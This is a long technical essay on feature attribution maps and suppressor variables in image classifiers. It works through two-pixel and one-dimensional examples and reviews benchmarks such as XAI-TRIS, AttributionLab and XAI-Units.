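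Integrated gradients with a zero baseline multiply each weight by the pixel's value. For the image with *x₁* = −0.2 and *x₂* = −0.9, this gives −0.14 to *x₁* and 0.64 to *x₂*. Ablation, which sets one pixel at a time to zero, changes the output by the same two amounts. The paper's formula for integrated gradients mistakenly contains squared pixel values, since the gradient of a linear function is constant along the path, but the conclusion that *x₂* receives importance still holds. Shapley values for the two pixels depend on what replaces a hidden pixel.

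### Pixel flipping, permutation and the pattern

Wilming and colleagues show that two common procedures for measuring how much predictions worsen without a feature both assign importance to *x₂*. One could argue that this is a less crude measure of importance than gradients.

Pixel flipping removes a feature and measures how much the prediction error rises. In a linear model, removing a feature means setting its weight to zero. With *α* as the weight on *x₁* (0.70 in the example), and the error measured as the mean squared difference between output and label, the increases are

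$$e_1 = 2\alpha - \alpha^2 + \alpha^2 s_1^2(2c^2 - 1), \qquad e_2 = \alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2$$

In the example, the error is 0.23 with both pixels, 0.48 without *x₂* and 1.25 without *x₁*. Pixel flipping therefore gives *x₁* an importance of 1.02 and *x₂* an importance of 0.25. This is a better ranking than the gradient's, but the importance of *x₂* is still well above zero and disappears only when *c* = 0.

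Permutation importance replaces a feature's value with its value from a randomly chosen other example. The corresponding increases are

$$e_1 = 2\alpha + 2\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2, \qquad e_2 = 2\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2$$

or 1.91 and 0.51. The figure for *x₂* is exactly twice the one from pixel flipping. Setting the weight to zero stops the classifier from cancelling the noise in *x₁*. Permutation does that too, and then adds an unrelated noise term of the same size.

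Researchers often use pixel flipping to grade other attribution methods, assuming that a faithful map gives the highest ranks to the pixels whose removal most harms the model's prediction. A map that left *x₂* blank would score lower on such a test. Wilming and colleagues conclude that these tests reward maps for giving importance to features like *x₂*, which their rule forbids. Defenders of faithfulness would reply that the model does use *x₂*.

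The group's own remedy for linear models, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014 for brain imaging, is the activation pattern. It measures how strongly each feature varies together with the model's output:

$$a_j = \operatorname{Cov}\big(x_j, f(x)\big)$$

The covariance for *x₂* is zero because the noise that *x₂* shares with *x₁* contributes *α c s₁s₂* and the negative weight on *x₂* contributes −*α c s₁s₂*. Computed within each class, the pattern is 0.20 for *x₁* and 0 for *x₂*. The pattern for *x₂* is zero for the best classifier because, if the output still varied with *x₂*, the classifier could have removed more noise.

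That reasoning also shows where the pattern can fail. If a model uses only *x₁*, with weight 1, its output still varies with *x₂* because the two pixels share noise. The pattern within each class is 0.80 for *x₁* and 0.51 for *x₂*. It gives substantial importance to a pixel that is unrelated to the label and that the model ignores, so the map is wrong by either standard. Computing the pattern from the label instead of the model's output would fix this, but the result would describe the data, not the model. The pattern's clean result in the example depends on the classifier having learned to subtract exactly the right amount.

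### From two pixels to 64

Wilming and colleagues had tested the same idea in their linear benchmark, on images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal has two blobs, in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor, which varies at random regardless of the label, has two blobs in the upper left and upper right corners. The upper right corner therefore contains no signal, but a classifier can use it to remove the distractor from the upper left.

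They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images and trained linear classifiers, which were nearly perfect at the highest signal strength. Even then, permutation importance, LIME, the raw weights and a version of SHAP that allows for correlations all placed significant importance on the upper right corner. (LIME, like Kernel SHAP, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input.) Permutation importance gave much less importance to the lower left corner, where the signal is free of the distractor, than to the upper right. In separating true signal pixels from the rest, LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, while the pattern came close to 1, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

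A linear classifier is a favourable case for the argument because its weights are the whole model, so we can see that it uses the corner without an attribution method. Deep networks may not learn to subtract noise as neatly. The benchmark also has no version with independent noise, so it compares methods but not backgrounds.

### The XAI-TRIS experiment

*XAI-TRIS* addresses both gaps. Clark and colleagues overlaid tetrominoes, the four-block pieces from *Tetris*, on the white noise, smoothed noise and greyscale photographs described earlier. In each of their four tasks, a network sorts the images into two classes.

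In the linear task, the network has to tell a T near the top left corner from an L near the bottom right. The multiplicative task keeps these positions, but the shape multiplies the background instead of adding to it. In the moving-shapes task, a smaller T or L can appear anywhere, rotated by any multiple of 90 degrees. In the fourth task, XOR, every image contains both shapes, each either brighter or darker than its surroundings. Images where both are brighter or both are darker belong to one class, and the rest belong to the other.

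The XOR task shows a limit of the group's rule. A pixel in the T is bright equally often in both classes, so on its own it has no association with the label. Applied to single pixels, the rule would count none of them as important in this task. Clark and colleagues count all pixels of both shapes as important, because the images are generated so that the shapes encode the label. That is a sensible choice, but a suppressor pixel is also useless alone and useful in combination. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the images were generated, and a doctor with a real scan doesn't have that knowledge.

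Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each task and background, and used 90 per cent for training. They trained a four-layer fully connected network and a small convolutional network (CNN) on every task, and logistic regression, a linear model, on the linear task only. They repeated the training five times and scored the maps only on test images that all the networks had classified correctly, so misclassified images can't account for low scores.

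In most cases, the maps were worse on smoothed noise than on white noise, and the scores varied more. The difference was clearest for the moving shapes when measured by importance mass accuracy, the share of a map's weight that falls on the shape. The two-pixel example predicts this result, and Clark and colleagues attribute it to suppressor pixels.

The scores were often poor on every background, and in many cases half or more of the weight fell outside the shapes. Only four averages exceeded 0.8, all for the CNN on moving shapes: integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on white noise, and LRP on photographs. LRP divides the output score among the neurons of the layer below, and repeats this down to the pixels.

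Gradient-based methods scored much like one another, and so did the SHAP variants. Deep SHAP, which combines Shapley values with DeepLIFT's backward pass, was not consistently better than Gradient SHAP on the CNN. The method closest to ablation in the comparison was permutation importance, applied to one pixel at a time. LIME failed throughout, which is unsurprising because it has to fit thousands of coefficients. Clark and colleagues present most scores as box plots, so the sizes of the differences between Shapley, gradient and permutation methods can only be read approximately from the charts.

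PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend the activation pattern to deep networks, did very well on the linear task and best of all on XOR. They did worse on moving shapes than on fixed ones because they rely on statistics gathered over the whole training set, which are a poor guide to an object whose position changes from image to image.

### The edge filter that beat the attribution methods

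Clark and colleagues also scored four maps made without using the network. One came from a Laplace filter, which compares each pixel with its immediate neighbours and responds strongly at edges. On backgrounds of smoothed noise, this filter outscored nearly all the attribution methods in the moving-shapes and XOR tasks.

Much of the Laplace filter's success comes from the smoothness of the background. The filter measures how abruptly the differences between neighbouring pixels change. In white noise, neighbouring pixels differ a lot everywhere, so the filter responds all over the image. Blurring the noise with a standard deviation of 10 pixels makes these differences about 20 times smaller, relative to the overall strength of the noise, and the filter's response to the background about 300 times weaker. Its map then shows little except the outlines of the shapes.

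The filter scored well even though the scoring doesn't particularly favour outlines. Clark and colleagues compared several idealised maps using their earth mover's score, and a map that traced only the shape's outline scored lower than one that marked part of its interior. The attribution methods must have put a good deal of weight in the wrong places to score below the filter.

Clark and colleagues argue that a method should at least beat such a filter before anyone relies on it, which is reasonable if the goal is to find the object. But the filter's map doesn't depend on the network, so its high score doesn't measure faithfulness.

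### Signal strength differed between the backgrounds

Clark and colleagues did not use the same signal strength on all backgrounds, which seriously complicates the comparison of white and smoothed noise. For each task and background, they tried 20 values of *α*, the share of the shape in the mixture, and picked one at which the networks reached an average test accuracy of at least 80 per cent. The table gives the chosen values, with the CNN's accuracy in brackets.

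| Task | White noise | Smoothed noise | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.03 (90.1%) | 0.02 (99.9%) | 0.1 (93.9%) |
| Multiplicative | 0.64 (100.0%) | 0.04 (98.5%) | 0.3 (91.3%) |
| Moving shapes | 0.575 (100.0%) | 0.375 (100.0%) | 0.6 (99.9%) |
| XOR | 0.1 (100.0%) | 0.1 (100.0%) | 0.2 (100.0%) |

In three of the four tasks, the shapes were weaker on smoothed noise than on white noise, by a factor of 16 in the multiplicative task. One of the three is the task with moving shapes, which showed the clearest drop in map quality. In that task, the ratio of shape to background, *α*/(1 − *α*), was 1.35 on white noise and 0.60 on smoothed noise, a factor of 2.25.

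That alone could lower the scores of methods that multiply by the pixel's value. Suppose integrated gradients put 80 per cent of their weight on the shape in white noise, four times as much as on the background. If the shape became 2.25 times dimmer relative to the background and the network's gradients stayed the same, the factor of four would shrink to about 1.8, and the importance mass accuracy would drop from 0.80 to 0.64 even without any suppressor pixels.

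The moving shapes were slightly stronger on photographs than on white noise. Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP nevertheless averaged above 0.8 on white noise but not on photographs, so a weaker signal can't explain their lower averages on photographs. LRP stayed above 0.8 on both, so not every method does poorly on a coherent background. Photographs also contain edges and objects of their own, so they differ from white noise in more than coherence.

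The XOR task gives the fairest comparison of the two kinds of noise, because both had a signal strength of 0.1 and the networks classified at least 99.9 per cent of the test images correctly on each. If anything, the shapes were easier to see on smoothed noise, where neighbouring background pixels hardly differ. A fainter shape or a weaker network therefore can't explain any drop in map quality in this task. But Clark and colleagues give no separate figure for XOR, and they describe the effect as strongest in the moving-shapes task, where signal strength differed between the two kinds of noise.

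Clark and colleagues mention that the signal strength could instead be fixed for all backgrounds. Because it was not, the moving-shapes comparison may overstate how much smoothing the noise harms the maps.

### Whether the networks subtract the background

Lower scores on smoothed noise do not prove that suppressor pixels are the cause. Clark and colleagues infer that the networks use suppressors partly from the maps. On smoothed noise, many maps of the logistic regression and the fully connected network showed halos of importance just outside the shapes, where the background is the best guide to the noise inside. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), which describes a shared platform for testing attribution methods, also cites maps as evidence that networks use suppressors. This reasoning is circular if the question is whether the maps are reliable. The logistic regression is an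 exception because its gradient map is identical to its weights, so a halo in that map means that the model does depend on those pixels.

The accuracies in the linear task are better evidence, because they don't depend on any attribution method. Before mixing, Clark and colleagues scaled the shape and the background so that the squares of their pixel values had the same sum. On white noise, the accuracy of the best possible classifier is then

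$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{32\sqrt{2}\,\alpha}{1 - \alpha}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At *α* = 0.03 this comes to 92 per cent, and the three architectures reached between 88 and 90. At *α* = 0.02 it would be 82 per cent. Yet on smoothed noise, at that lower strength, all three reached at least 99.9 per cent. They can only have done so by using the relations between pixels to cancel noise.

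Some of that cancelling could happen within the shapes. Clark and colleagues softened the shapes' edges, so the rim of each shape is mostly background, and a network could use the rim to correct the middle. Their ground truth includes the rim, so a map that highlighted it would not score lower. A more direct test of suppression would replace the background just outside a shape with noise from another image. A drop in the network's accuracy would mean it had been using those pixels.

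Smoothed noise could also spoil gradient maps without any subtraction. After a 10-pixel blur, about 30 broad patterns account for more than 99.9 per cent of the noise's variance in a 4,096-pixel image. Training mostly adjusts a network's weights along the directions in which its inputs vary. Along the thousands of other directions, the weights can stay near their random starting values, which hardly affects the output but adds noise to the gradient at every pixel. White noise varies in all directions, so training adjusts the weights along all of them. Clark and colleagues trained their networks without regularisation, the usual way of shrinking weights that training leaves near their starting values.

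Leftover weights would scatter importance over the whole image, whereas subtraction would concentrate it around the shapes. The halos are evidence for subtraction in the logistic regression and the fully connected network, but Clark and colleagues don't describe halos for the CNN. Retraining the networks with regularisation would show how much of the false importance comes from leftover weights. Visual prominence is another possible cause. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) found that it mattered far more than suppression for watermarks on photographs of cats and dogs.

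Networks with similar accuracy could still produce different maps. In the XOR task, both networks classified almost every image correctly, but the fully connected network did relatively better on the maps. It also did relatively better in the multiplicative task, where the shapes stay in place as they do in XOR. The CNN had better maps for moving shapes.

### Artificial lesions on real brain scans

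Blurred noise and *Tetris* pieces look little like the medical images for which doctors might want an attribution map. In *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024) used slices from magnetic resonance scans of about 1,000 healthy adults as backgrounds. They multiplied three to five artificial lesions onto each slice, designed to resemble the white patches that appear in ageing brains. The lesions in a slice were either all regular or all irregular, and a network had to identify which.

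The researchers sorted the lesions by comparing each one's area with that of a circle with the same perimeter. A circle scores 1 and a square 0.79. Regular lesions had to score above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4. The researchers multiplied the scan by the lesions, so brain tissue remains visible inside them, and a network could use the tissue outside to help remove the tissue inside. Oliveira and colleagues say only that suppressors may arise this way.

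They tested seven methods, including gradient saliency, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP, on VGG-16, a large convolutional network. They measured precision, the fraction of top-ranked pixels that lay on lesions. The methods differed widely in precision on images that the network had classified correctly. In the example maps, most methods found most of the lesions but generally not all.

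The study mainly examined how pretraining affects the maps. One version of the network was pretrained to classify ordinary photographs, and another to tell men's brain scans from women's. The version pretrained on photographs told the lesions apart more accurately. But the maps from the version pretrained on brain scans appeared to contain less of the surrounding brain structure, especially with deconvolution and guided backpropagation, two variants of the gradient method. Clark and colleagues conclude that pretraining on the same kind of image produces better maps.

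This complicates the link between accuracy and map quality that Shi and colleagues proposed. Oliveira and colleagues found a substantial correlation between the two, but the effect of pretraining remained after they corrected for this correlation. One possible reason is that a network that has already learned the normal structure of brains responds less to it when detecting lesions. The experiment didn't test lesions on independent noise or measure whether the networks used the tissue around the lesions. It shows that background structure appears in the maps of accurate networks on realistic scans, but it doesn't show that suppression is the cause.

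## The view that importance on the background can be correct

Some researchers think an attribution map can be correct when it gives weight to an irrelevant background pixel. If a network's output depends on that pixel, a map faithful to the model has to mark it. By this standard, the halos around the shapes in *XAI-TRIS* could be accurate, and a method that removed them would hide how the network works. To test methods against this standard, researchers need to know which inputs affect a network's output, and they can't learn this from the data alone. They have built networks by hand, cut connections inside networks, and altered images and labels so that a network has to use a particular feature.

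### What the second pixel contributes

In the two-pixel example, a classifier that uses only *x₁*, the label plus noise, makes a mistake whenever the noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction. With *s₁²* = 0.8, its accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{s_1}\right) = 86.8\%$$

The best classifier also subtracts the part of the noise that *x₂* reveals. With *c* = 0.8, the standard deviation of the noise falls from 0.89 to 0.54, and accuracy rises to

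$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{s_1\sqrt{1-c^2}}\right) = 96.9\%$$

The error rate drops from 13.2 to 3.1 per cent, so *x₂* prevents about three quarters of the mistakes.

Leaving *x₂* off the map also hides a weakness in the classifier. Suppose a camera fault breaks the correlation, so that *x₂* varies as much as before but no longer shares any noise with *x₁*. The classifier still subtracts *x₂*, but this now adds noise, and accuracy falls to 80.9 per cent, which is worse than if it ignored *x₂*. An engineer who trusted the map would have no reason to check that pixel.

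Faithfulness doesn't determine how much weight *x₂* should get. Gradient saliency gives the two pixels almost equal weight, but setting *x₂* to zero lowers accuracy only to 86.8 per cent, whereas setting *x₁* to zero lowers it to 50. Sarpong and Commey point out that researchers use several measures of faithfulness that aren't equivalent. Some researchers remove the top-ranked features and record the drop in the prediction, some keep only those features, and others check whether the scores add up to the total change in output, a test that integrated gradients and exact Shapley values pass automatically.

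### Networks with weights set by hand

Zhang and colleagues avoided choosing among these measures by designing networks that they fully understood. In their main *AttributionLab* task, each image contains four patches of different colours on a dark grey background, and the network outputs the colour with the most pixels. Its early layers detect each colour and its later layers count the pixels. All pixels of the winning colour contribute equally to the answer, all pixels of the other colours contribute equally against it, and the background contributes nothing.

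Zhang and colleagues scored each map by combining precision with recall, the share of the true importance that the map captures, and set a pass mark of 0.5. Integrated gradients and ablation both failed with a black baseline and passed when the baseline was the exact grey of the background. The two colours look nearly the same, but the researchers had made the network respond erratically to colours it was not designed for, as trained networks often do with unfamiliar inputs. Blacking out part of the plain background could therefore change the output.

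Deep SHAP, the Shapley approximation in the test, located the relevant pixels well enough to pass. It failed when it also had to show which pixels supported the answer and which counted against it. The rankings include guided backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency, but not gradient saliency itself.

In a simpler task, the background really was black, and the network's output depended only on the number of white pixels. Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP had the best possible precision and recall on nearly every image in this task. Ablation did somewhat worse, probably because its five-pixel-wide windows covered both white and black pixels.

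These results show that a method can assign importance to a background that the network ignores, even when there is nothing to suppress. Such importance is wrong by either standard. But because the backgrounds are a single flat colour, the test can't show whether a method gives a suppressor pixel the right weight. Testing that would require a hand-built network that subtracts smoothed noise from an overlaid shape.

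### Cutting the connections

A common test of attribution methods puts four photographs in a two-by-two grid and checks whether the map for one class falls on the right photograph. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, noticed that this test can penalize faithful maps. If two of the photographs show different breeds of dog, the network's score for one breed can depend on the other dog, so a map that marks both dogs may be faithful.

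Rao and colleagues therefore passed each of the four photographs through the network's convolutional layers separately and gave each its own output. The other three photographs then couldn't affect the output for the top-left one, so any importance on them had to be an error. The bottom-right photograph belonged to the same class as the top-left one, to catch methods that mark anything typical of the class. They made 2,000 maps per method, using two networks trained on ImageNet.

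Gradient saliency and integrated gradients were close to perfect because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Ablation also did well, because covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the output, although a square that straddles a border can assign some importance to disconnected pixels. Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late layer by their average gradients, failed by marking both photographs of the repeated class. RISE also did poorly, because it scores pixels by the network's output under random masks, so irrelevant pixels get credit when they are visible at the same time as relevant ones.

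Rao and colleagues didn't test a Shapley method. Shapley sampling with a fixed baseline would give disconnected pixels exactly zero importance, because revealing such a pixel never changes the output. Kernel SHAP might give them a little importance by chance, since it fits a regression to a limited number of random masks.

This is an easy test for gradient methods, and the ordinary grid, with its connections intact, was much harder for them. On that grid, their pixel-level maps put positive importance outside the correct photograph nearly as often as inside it. Heavily blurring the integrated gradients made them fall on the correct photograph much more often. Blurring a signed map lets positive and negative values cancel, so much of the stray importance came from neighbouring pixels with opposite effects. This weakens the argument that the maps faithfully record a network that uses the whole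 grid, although each value may correctly describe its own pixel even if the region as a whole hardly affects the output. A map of absolute values, which *XAI-TRIS* scores, would still show that region as important.

### Planting a feature the network has to use

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) used ordinary trained networks and changed the data instead. Planting a feature that predicts the label isn't enough to establish the correct attribution, because a network may not use that feature. An earlier test put dogs and birds on backgrounds that perfectly predicted their class, and treated the background as the correct attribution. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those images was highly accurate on the animals alone and on the backgrounds alone.

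They solved this by making the original content useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two bird species, assigned the labels by coin flip, and then altered every image in one of the two new classes with a watermark, blurring, noise, or a change of brightness or hue. Only a network that detects the alteration can therefore reliably do better than guessing. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95 per cent accuracy on test images.

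Zhou and colleagues argue that maps of these networks should put nearly all their weight on the area where the alteration can appear. No method did so consistently. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69 per cent of the weight on areas that made up 40 per cent of the image. An evenly spread map would put 40 per cent there. Gradient saliency and LIME did worse, and the comparison didn't include patch ablation. The maps often located a watermark that was present but did less well on images without one, although a missing watermark also gives the network evidence.

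The 69 per cent may understate how faithful the maps were. Zhou and colleagues assume that relying on features unrelated to the label can only reduce accuracy, which isn't true of suppressors. For example, a network can detect that part of a photograph is too bright by comparing it with its surroundings. The surroundings carry no information about the label on their own, but they help the network predict it, so a faithful map would mark them. This matters less for a watermark, which a network can recognise by its shape.

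### Later tests

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) combines hand-built networks for tables of numbers with trained networks for images and text. In one of the hand-built networks, some inputs cancel the effect of others, which is fairly close to suppression. Shapley sampling had the lowest error on this network, 0.055, compared with 0.175 for integrated gradients and 0.470 for Kernel SHAP. Lee and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients did badly because the cancellation pushes the network's internal gradients to zero.

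On text, a different method, ablation, did best. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared, then measured how much importance each method assigned to that word. Ablation scored 1.00, Shapley sampling 0.67, Kernel SHAP 0.14 and integrated gradients 0.04. A single word that the response requires is the easiest case for ablation, so this ranking may not hold for features that can replace one another.

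Lee and colleagues placed shapes and dinosaurs on photographs of textures. When the texture was unrelated to the label, three gradient-based methods put about 95 per cent of their weight on the object for a convolutional network and about 70 per cent for a vision transformer. The convolutional result shows that a coherent background doesn't always attract false importance. When the texture helped to predict the label, the convolutional network's maps put only about half their weight on the object, and the network's average accuracy rose from 86 to 93 per cent. If the network had learned to use the texture, as they conclude, the importance on the background was right by both standards.

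Two other tests planted shortcuts in photographs. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained on images of cats and cars, with a white square in the corner of every car image. The network was 98 per cent accurate with the square present and 63 per cent accurate without it. Gradient saliency peaked in that corner in 96 per cent of marked images but only 56 per cent of clean ones, so here too the method was worse at showing that a network relies on the absence of a feature.

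*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) varied how many of the zebra images in a horse-or-zebra task had a watermark. Once the share passed a quarter, the watermark's average rank among 12 image segments in LRP maps improved only from 2.3 to 1.5, while the watermark's effect on accuracy grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points. A high rank showed that the network used the watermark, but did not reliably show how much.

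### The reply from the Berlin group

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) accept in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that most attribution methods are meant to find the inputs a model uses, but they object that people read the maps as evidence about the label. For example, a radiologist who sees importance on tissue unrelated to cancer may reject a sound model.

They also doubt that "using a feature" has a clear meaning. Suppose *x₁* = *y* − *x₂*, where *y* is the label and *x₂* is independent of it. A model that adds the two inputs recovers *y* exactly, so its output is also independent of *x₂*. If *x₂* is the lighting and somebody dims the lamp, *x₁* changes by the opposite amount and the output stays the same. But editing *x₂* in the image file without changing *x₁* changes the output.

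Gradients and ablation measure the effect of editing the image file. Whether that is the right thing to measure depends on which kinds of change one is worried about. A broken sensor or tampering can change one pixel without the other, but a change in the lighting can't.

Haufe and colleagues also extend the group's objection beyond pixel flipping to other deletion tests of faithfulness. They argue that such a test is itself an attribution method, with the same bias towards suppressors as the maps it is used to evaluate.

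Zhang and colleagues found that these tests can also be unreliable measures of faithfulness, the property they are meant to assess. They ranked attribution methods by how well they matched the known workings of the colour-counting network, and compared that ranking with the rankings from two common tests. The rank correlation was 0.47 for a test that deletes pixels in order of importance, and 0.02 for one that adds them to a black image. When they removed the network's erratic response to unfamiliar colours, the correlations rose to 0.61 and 0.42.

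The objection to deletion applies to only some tests of faithfulness. The disconnected grid and Zhang and colleagues' comparison with the known workings of their networks avoid it because they take the correct answer from the wiring. The objection does apply to *XAI-Units*, where Lee and colleagues derived the correct scores for their hand-built networks by replacing inputs with a baseline.

### Debugging a model and learning about a disease

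*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives an example in which both standards seem reasonable. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has already eaten breakfast. In the paper's model, 15 per cent of patients have diabetes, which raises glucose by 40 units, and each gram of carbohydrate at breakfast raises it by 0.4. Carbohydrate intake at breakfast is unrelated to whether a patient has diabetes. Yet for a glucose reading of 135, the paper's formula gives a 0.3 per cent probability of diabetes if the patient ate 100 grams of carbohydrate, and 99.9 per cent if they ate 20.

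The doctor needs to know that the prediction depends on breakfast, because a wrong entry for breakfast could reverse the diagnosis. A researcher looking for causes of diabetes needs a method that gives breakfast no importance, because ordinary Shapley values would make a large breakfast look protective. Martin and Haufe's version of Shapley values does this by treating the glucose level as if an experimenter had set it, which removes the link between breakfast and diabetes. But it requires a diagram of what causes what, which hardly anyone has for the pixels of a photograph.

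They also concede that a feature's own association with the label isn't enough to define importance, as the XOR task shows. Their example, the product of two independent variables that are each 0 or 1, doesn't show this, because each variable is associated with the product, which is more likely to be 1 when either variable is 1.

For debugging, a map has to be faithful to the model. Zhou and colleagues describe a cancer centre that stamps the time on its X-rays, so the stamp predicts cancer. Suppose one network uses the stamp and another uses only the tissue. A map that marks the stamp is correct about the data for both networks, because the stamp is associated with the label, but it is faithful only to the network that uses the stamp. Marking the suppressor pixel *x₂*, by contrast, is faithful to the model but incorrect about the data.

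Shapley values that share credit according to correlations in the data can mistakenly give importance to a feature the model does not use, just as an attribution map can mark a stamp that the model ignores. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years without giving it body mass index, and these Shapley values still gave body mass index importance. The researchers note that this can help reveal when a model relies indirectly on an attribute that its designers left out. For explaining the model itself, *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends Shapley values that ignore those correlations.

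A shortcut and a suppressor can look the same even on a perfectly faithful map, so debugging takes more than the map. Clark and colleagues note in *Feature salience* that a network may use a watermark only to remove noise, which isn't shortcut learning. Training a second classifier on the highlighted background alone would help to distinguish a shortcut from a suppressor. With only the time stamp, it would predict cancer better than chance, but with only *x₂* its accuracy would stay at 50 per cent.

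## Whether the background carries information about the object

Shi and colleagues pasted their objects over the background, whereas Clark and colleagues overlaid theirs, which probably explains why coherent backgrounds harmed the maps in only one of the two benchmarks. When a shape is overlaid on a coherent background, the nearby pixels help a classifier work out what the shape added, but they don't help when an object is pasted in a fixed place. This explanation is an inference, because neither group compared overlaid with pasted objects, and the benchmarks also used different networks, scores and signal strengths.

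### What the surroundings reveal

Suppose an object adds 1 to the background, and a pixel where the object might be is 1.2. If the background is smooth and the pixel just outside is 0.2, the background inside is probably close to 0.2, so the object is probably there. If the outside pixel is 1.1 instead, the background alone could account for the 1.2. If the background is independent noise, the outside pixel doesn't help estimate the background inside. If the object is pasted over the background instead of added to it, there is no background inside the outline to estimate.

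Martin and Haufe call a feature a suppressor if the paths that connect it to the label in a causal diagram contain colliders. A collider is a variable with two causes, and knowing its value links the causes even if they are otherwise unrelated. For example, if a lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off, it probably rained. An overlaid pixel is a collider because the label and the background both affect its value. Pasting removes the background's effect on that pixel, so the path disappears.

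The same point follows from the probability of the image. Write *x_O* for the pixels inside the outline, *x_B* for the rest, and *y* for the label. For an overlaid object,

$$p(x \mid y) = p(x_B)\,p(x_O \mid x_B, y)$$

and for an object pasted in a fixed place,

$$p(x \mid y) = p(x_B)\,p(x_O \mid y)$$

A classifier finds the most probable class by comparing these values across classes. The factor *p(x_B)* is the same for every class, so it cancels. For the pasted object, no other factor contains *x_B*, so the best classifier does not depend on the background, whether it is speckle or a flower. For the overlaid object, the second factor still contains *x_B* unless the noise is independent.

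This explains why photographic backgrounds need not harm the maps of pasted objects, but not why they improved them. A real network has to learn from examples to ignore the background, and the formula doesn't show which kind of background makes that easier.

Multiplying the background by the shape has a similar effect to adding the shape to it. If the shape dims a smooth background by 4 per cent, a small step appears at the outline. In independent noise, where neighbouring pixels already differ greatly, the same dimming is almost impossible to detect.

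A smaller, 8 by 8 pixel version of *XAI-TRIS* provides good evidence that networks exploit these relations. In its linear task, the shape made up 18 per cent of the mixture on white noise and 1.25 per cent on smoothed noise. With a 1.25 per cent share on white noise, the best possible classifier would be right only 53 per cent of the time. On smoothed noise, the logistic regression and the fully connected network reached 99.9 per cent accuracy and the convolutional network reached 86.4 per cent, so they must have cancelled most of the background. The small shapes have no softened rim to help with this, although a network might still cancel some noise by comparing pixels within the shapes.

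### Pasted objects that move

When a pasted object can appear anywhere, the background becomes useful again, because it helps to show where the object is. If all *K* positions are equally likely, the probability of the image is an average over them:

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(x_{O_k} \mid y)\,p(x_{B_k})$$

Here *O_k* is the square that the object would cover at position *k*, and *B_k* is everything else. Shi and colleagues' images allow 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions. The background factor no longer cancels, because it differs between positions. It is high if everything outside the square looks like ordinary background, and low if part of a frog lies outside the square.

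Coherence in the background or the object can make the object easier to find. A square pasted onto a smooth background usually has a visible seam, and the pixels on both sides of the seam help to locate it. The object also stands out on speckle because it is smoother than its surroundings.

The background matters to the best classifier only while the object's position is uncertain. Once a single position accounts for nearly the whole sum, its background factor cancels as before. A small photograph of a frog on speckle is easy to locate, so the best classifier would depend very little on the background even when the frog moves. An overlaid shape, however, still has noise inside it even when its exact position is known.

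### A row of pixels

A one-dimensional example shows how a model can improve while its attribution map gets worse. Each image is a long row of pixels. The background has variance 1 at every pixel, and its values at two pixels d apart have a correlation of 0.9^d. In half of the images, an object adds 1 to the same eight adjacent pixels. The classifier has to tell whether the object is there.

For a known signal *s* in Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, the best classifier is a weighted sum of the pixels. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* gives the weights as

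$$w = \Sigma^{-1}s$$

With independent noise, Σ is the identity matrix, so the weights are 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring pixels, the weights are 0.05 on each of the object's six interior pixels, 4.79 on each of its edge pixels, −4.74 on the background pixel just outside each edge, and 0 elsewhere.

The classifier has become an edge detector. The difference in noise between two neighbouring pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.45, so a jump of 1 at the object's edge stands out. The interior pixels add little because the object raises them all by the same amount, which is hard to distinguish from a broad fluctuation in the noise.

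Gradient saliency for this classifier is the absolute value of the weights. 51 per cent of it falls on the object, compared with 100 per cent when the background is independent noise. Making the object brighter or fainter multiplies all the weights by the same number, so this share does not change.

The classifier detects the object better on correlated noise than on independent noise, with accuracy rising from 92.1 to 94.2 per cent. Detectability, a standard measure that *Approximating the Hotelling observer with autoencoder-learned efficient channels* defines as a signal-to-noise ratio, is the difference between the classifier's average output with and without the object, divided by the output's standard deviation. Its square rises from 8 to 9.9. Without the two pixels just outside the object, squared detectability would be only 1.4 and accuracy 72 per cent, so the classifier relies heavily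 on these two background pixels.

Integrated gradients, single-pixel ablation and Shapley values all give a pixel its weight times its value when the baseline is zero. The choice of method therefore makes little difference in this example. On images that contain the object, about 60 per cent of the absolute attribution on average falls on the object. The rest falls on pixels outside it because the classifier uses those pixels too.

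Patch ablation can differ because it adds up the contributions of all the pixels in a patch. If one patch covers both an inner edge pixel and its outside neighbour, most of the shared noise cancels and the patch's score mainly reflects the object. If the border between two patches falls on the object's edge, the outside pixel's contribution stays in the neighbouring patch. This alignment helped ablation with centred, pasted objects, but it could produce more false-positive importance with overlaid ones.

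### Why wide objects become harder to detect

Correlated noise doesn't always help the classifier. If the object is 20 pixels wide, squared detectability falls from 20 on independent noise to about 10.5, and accuracy from 98.7 to 94.8 per cent. The map also gets worse, with 53 per cent of its weight on the object. For an object *n* pixels wide and a neighbour correlation *ρ*, squared detectability is

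$$d^2 = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho} + \frac{2\rho}{1-\rho^2}$$

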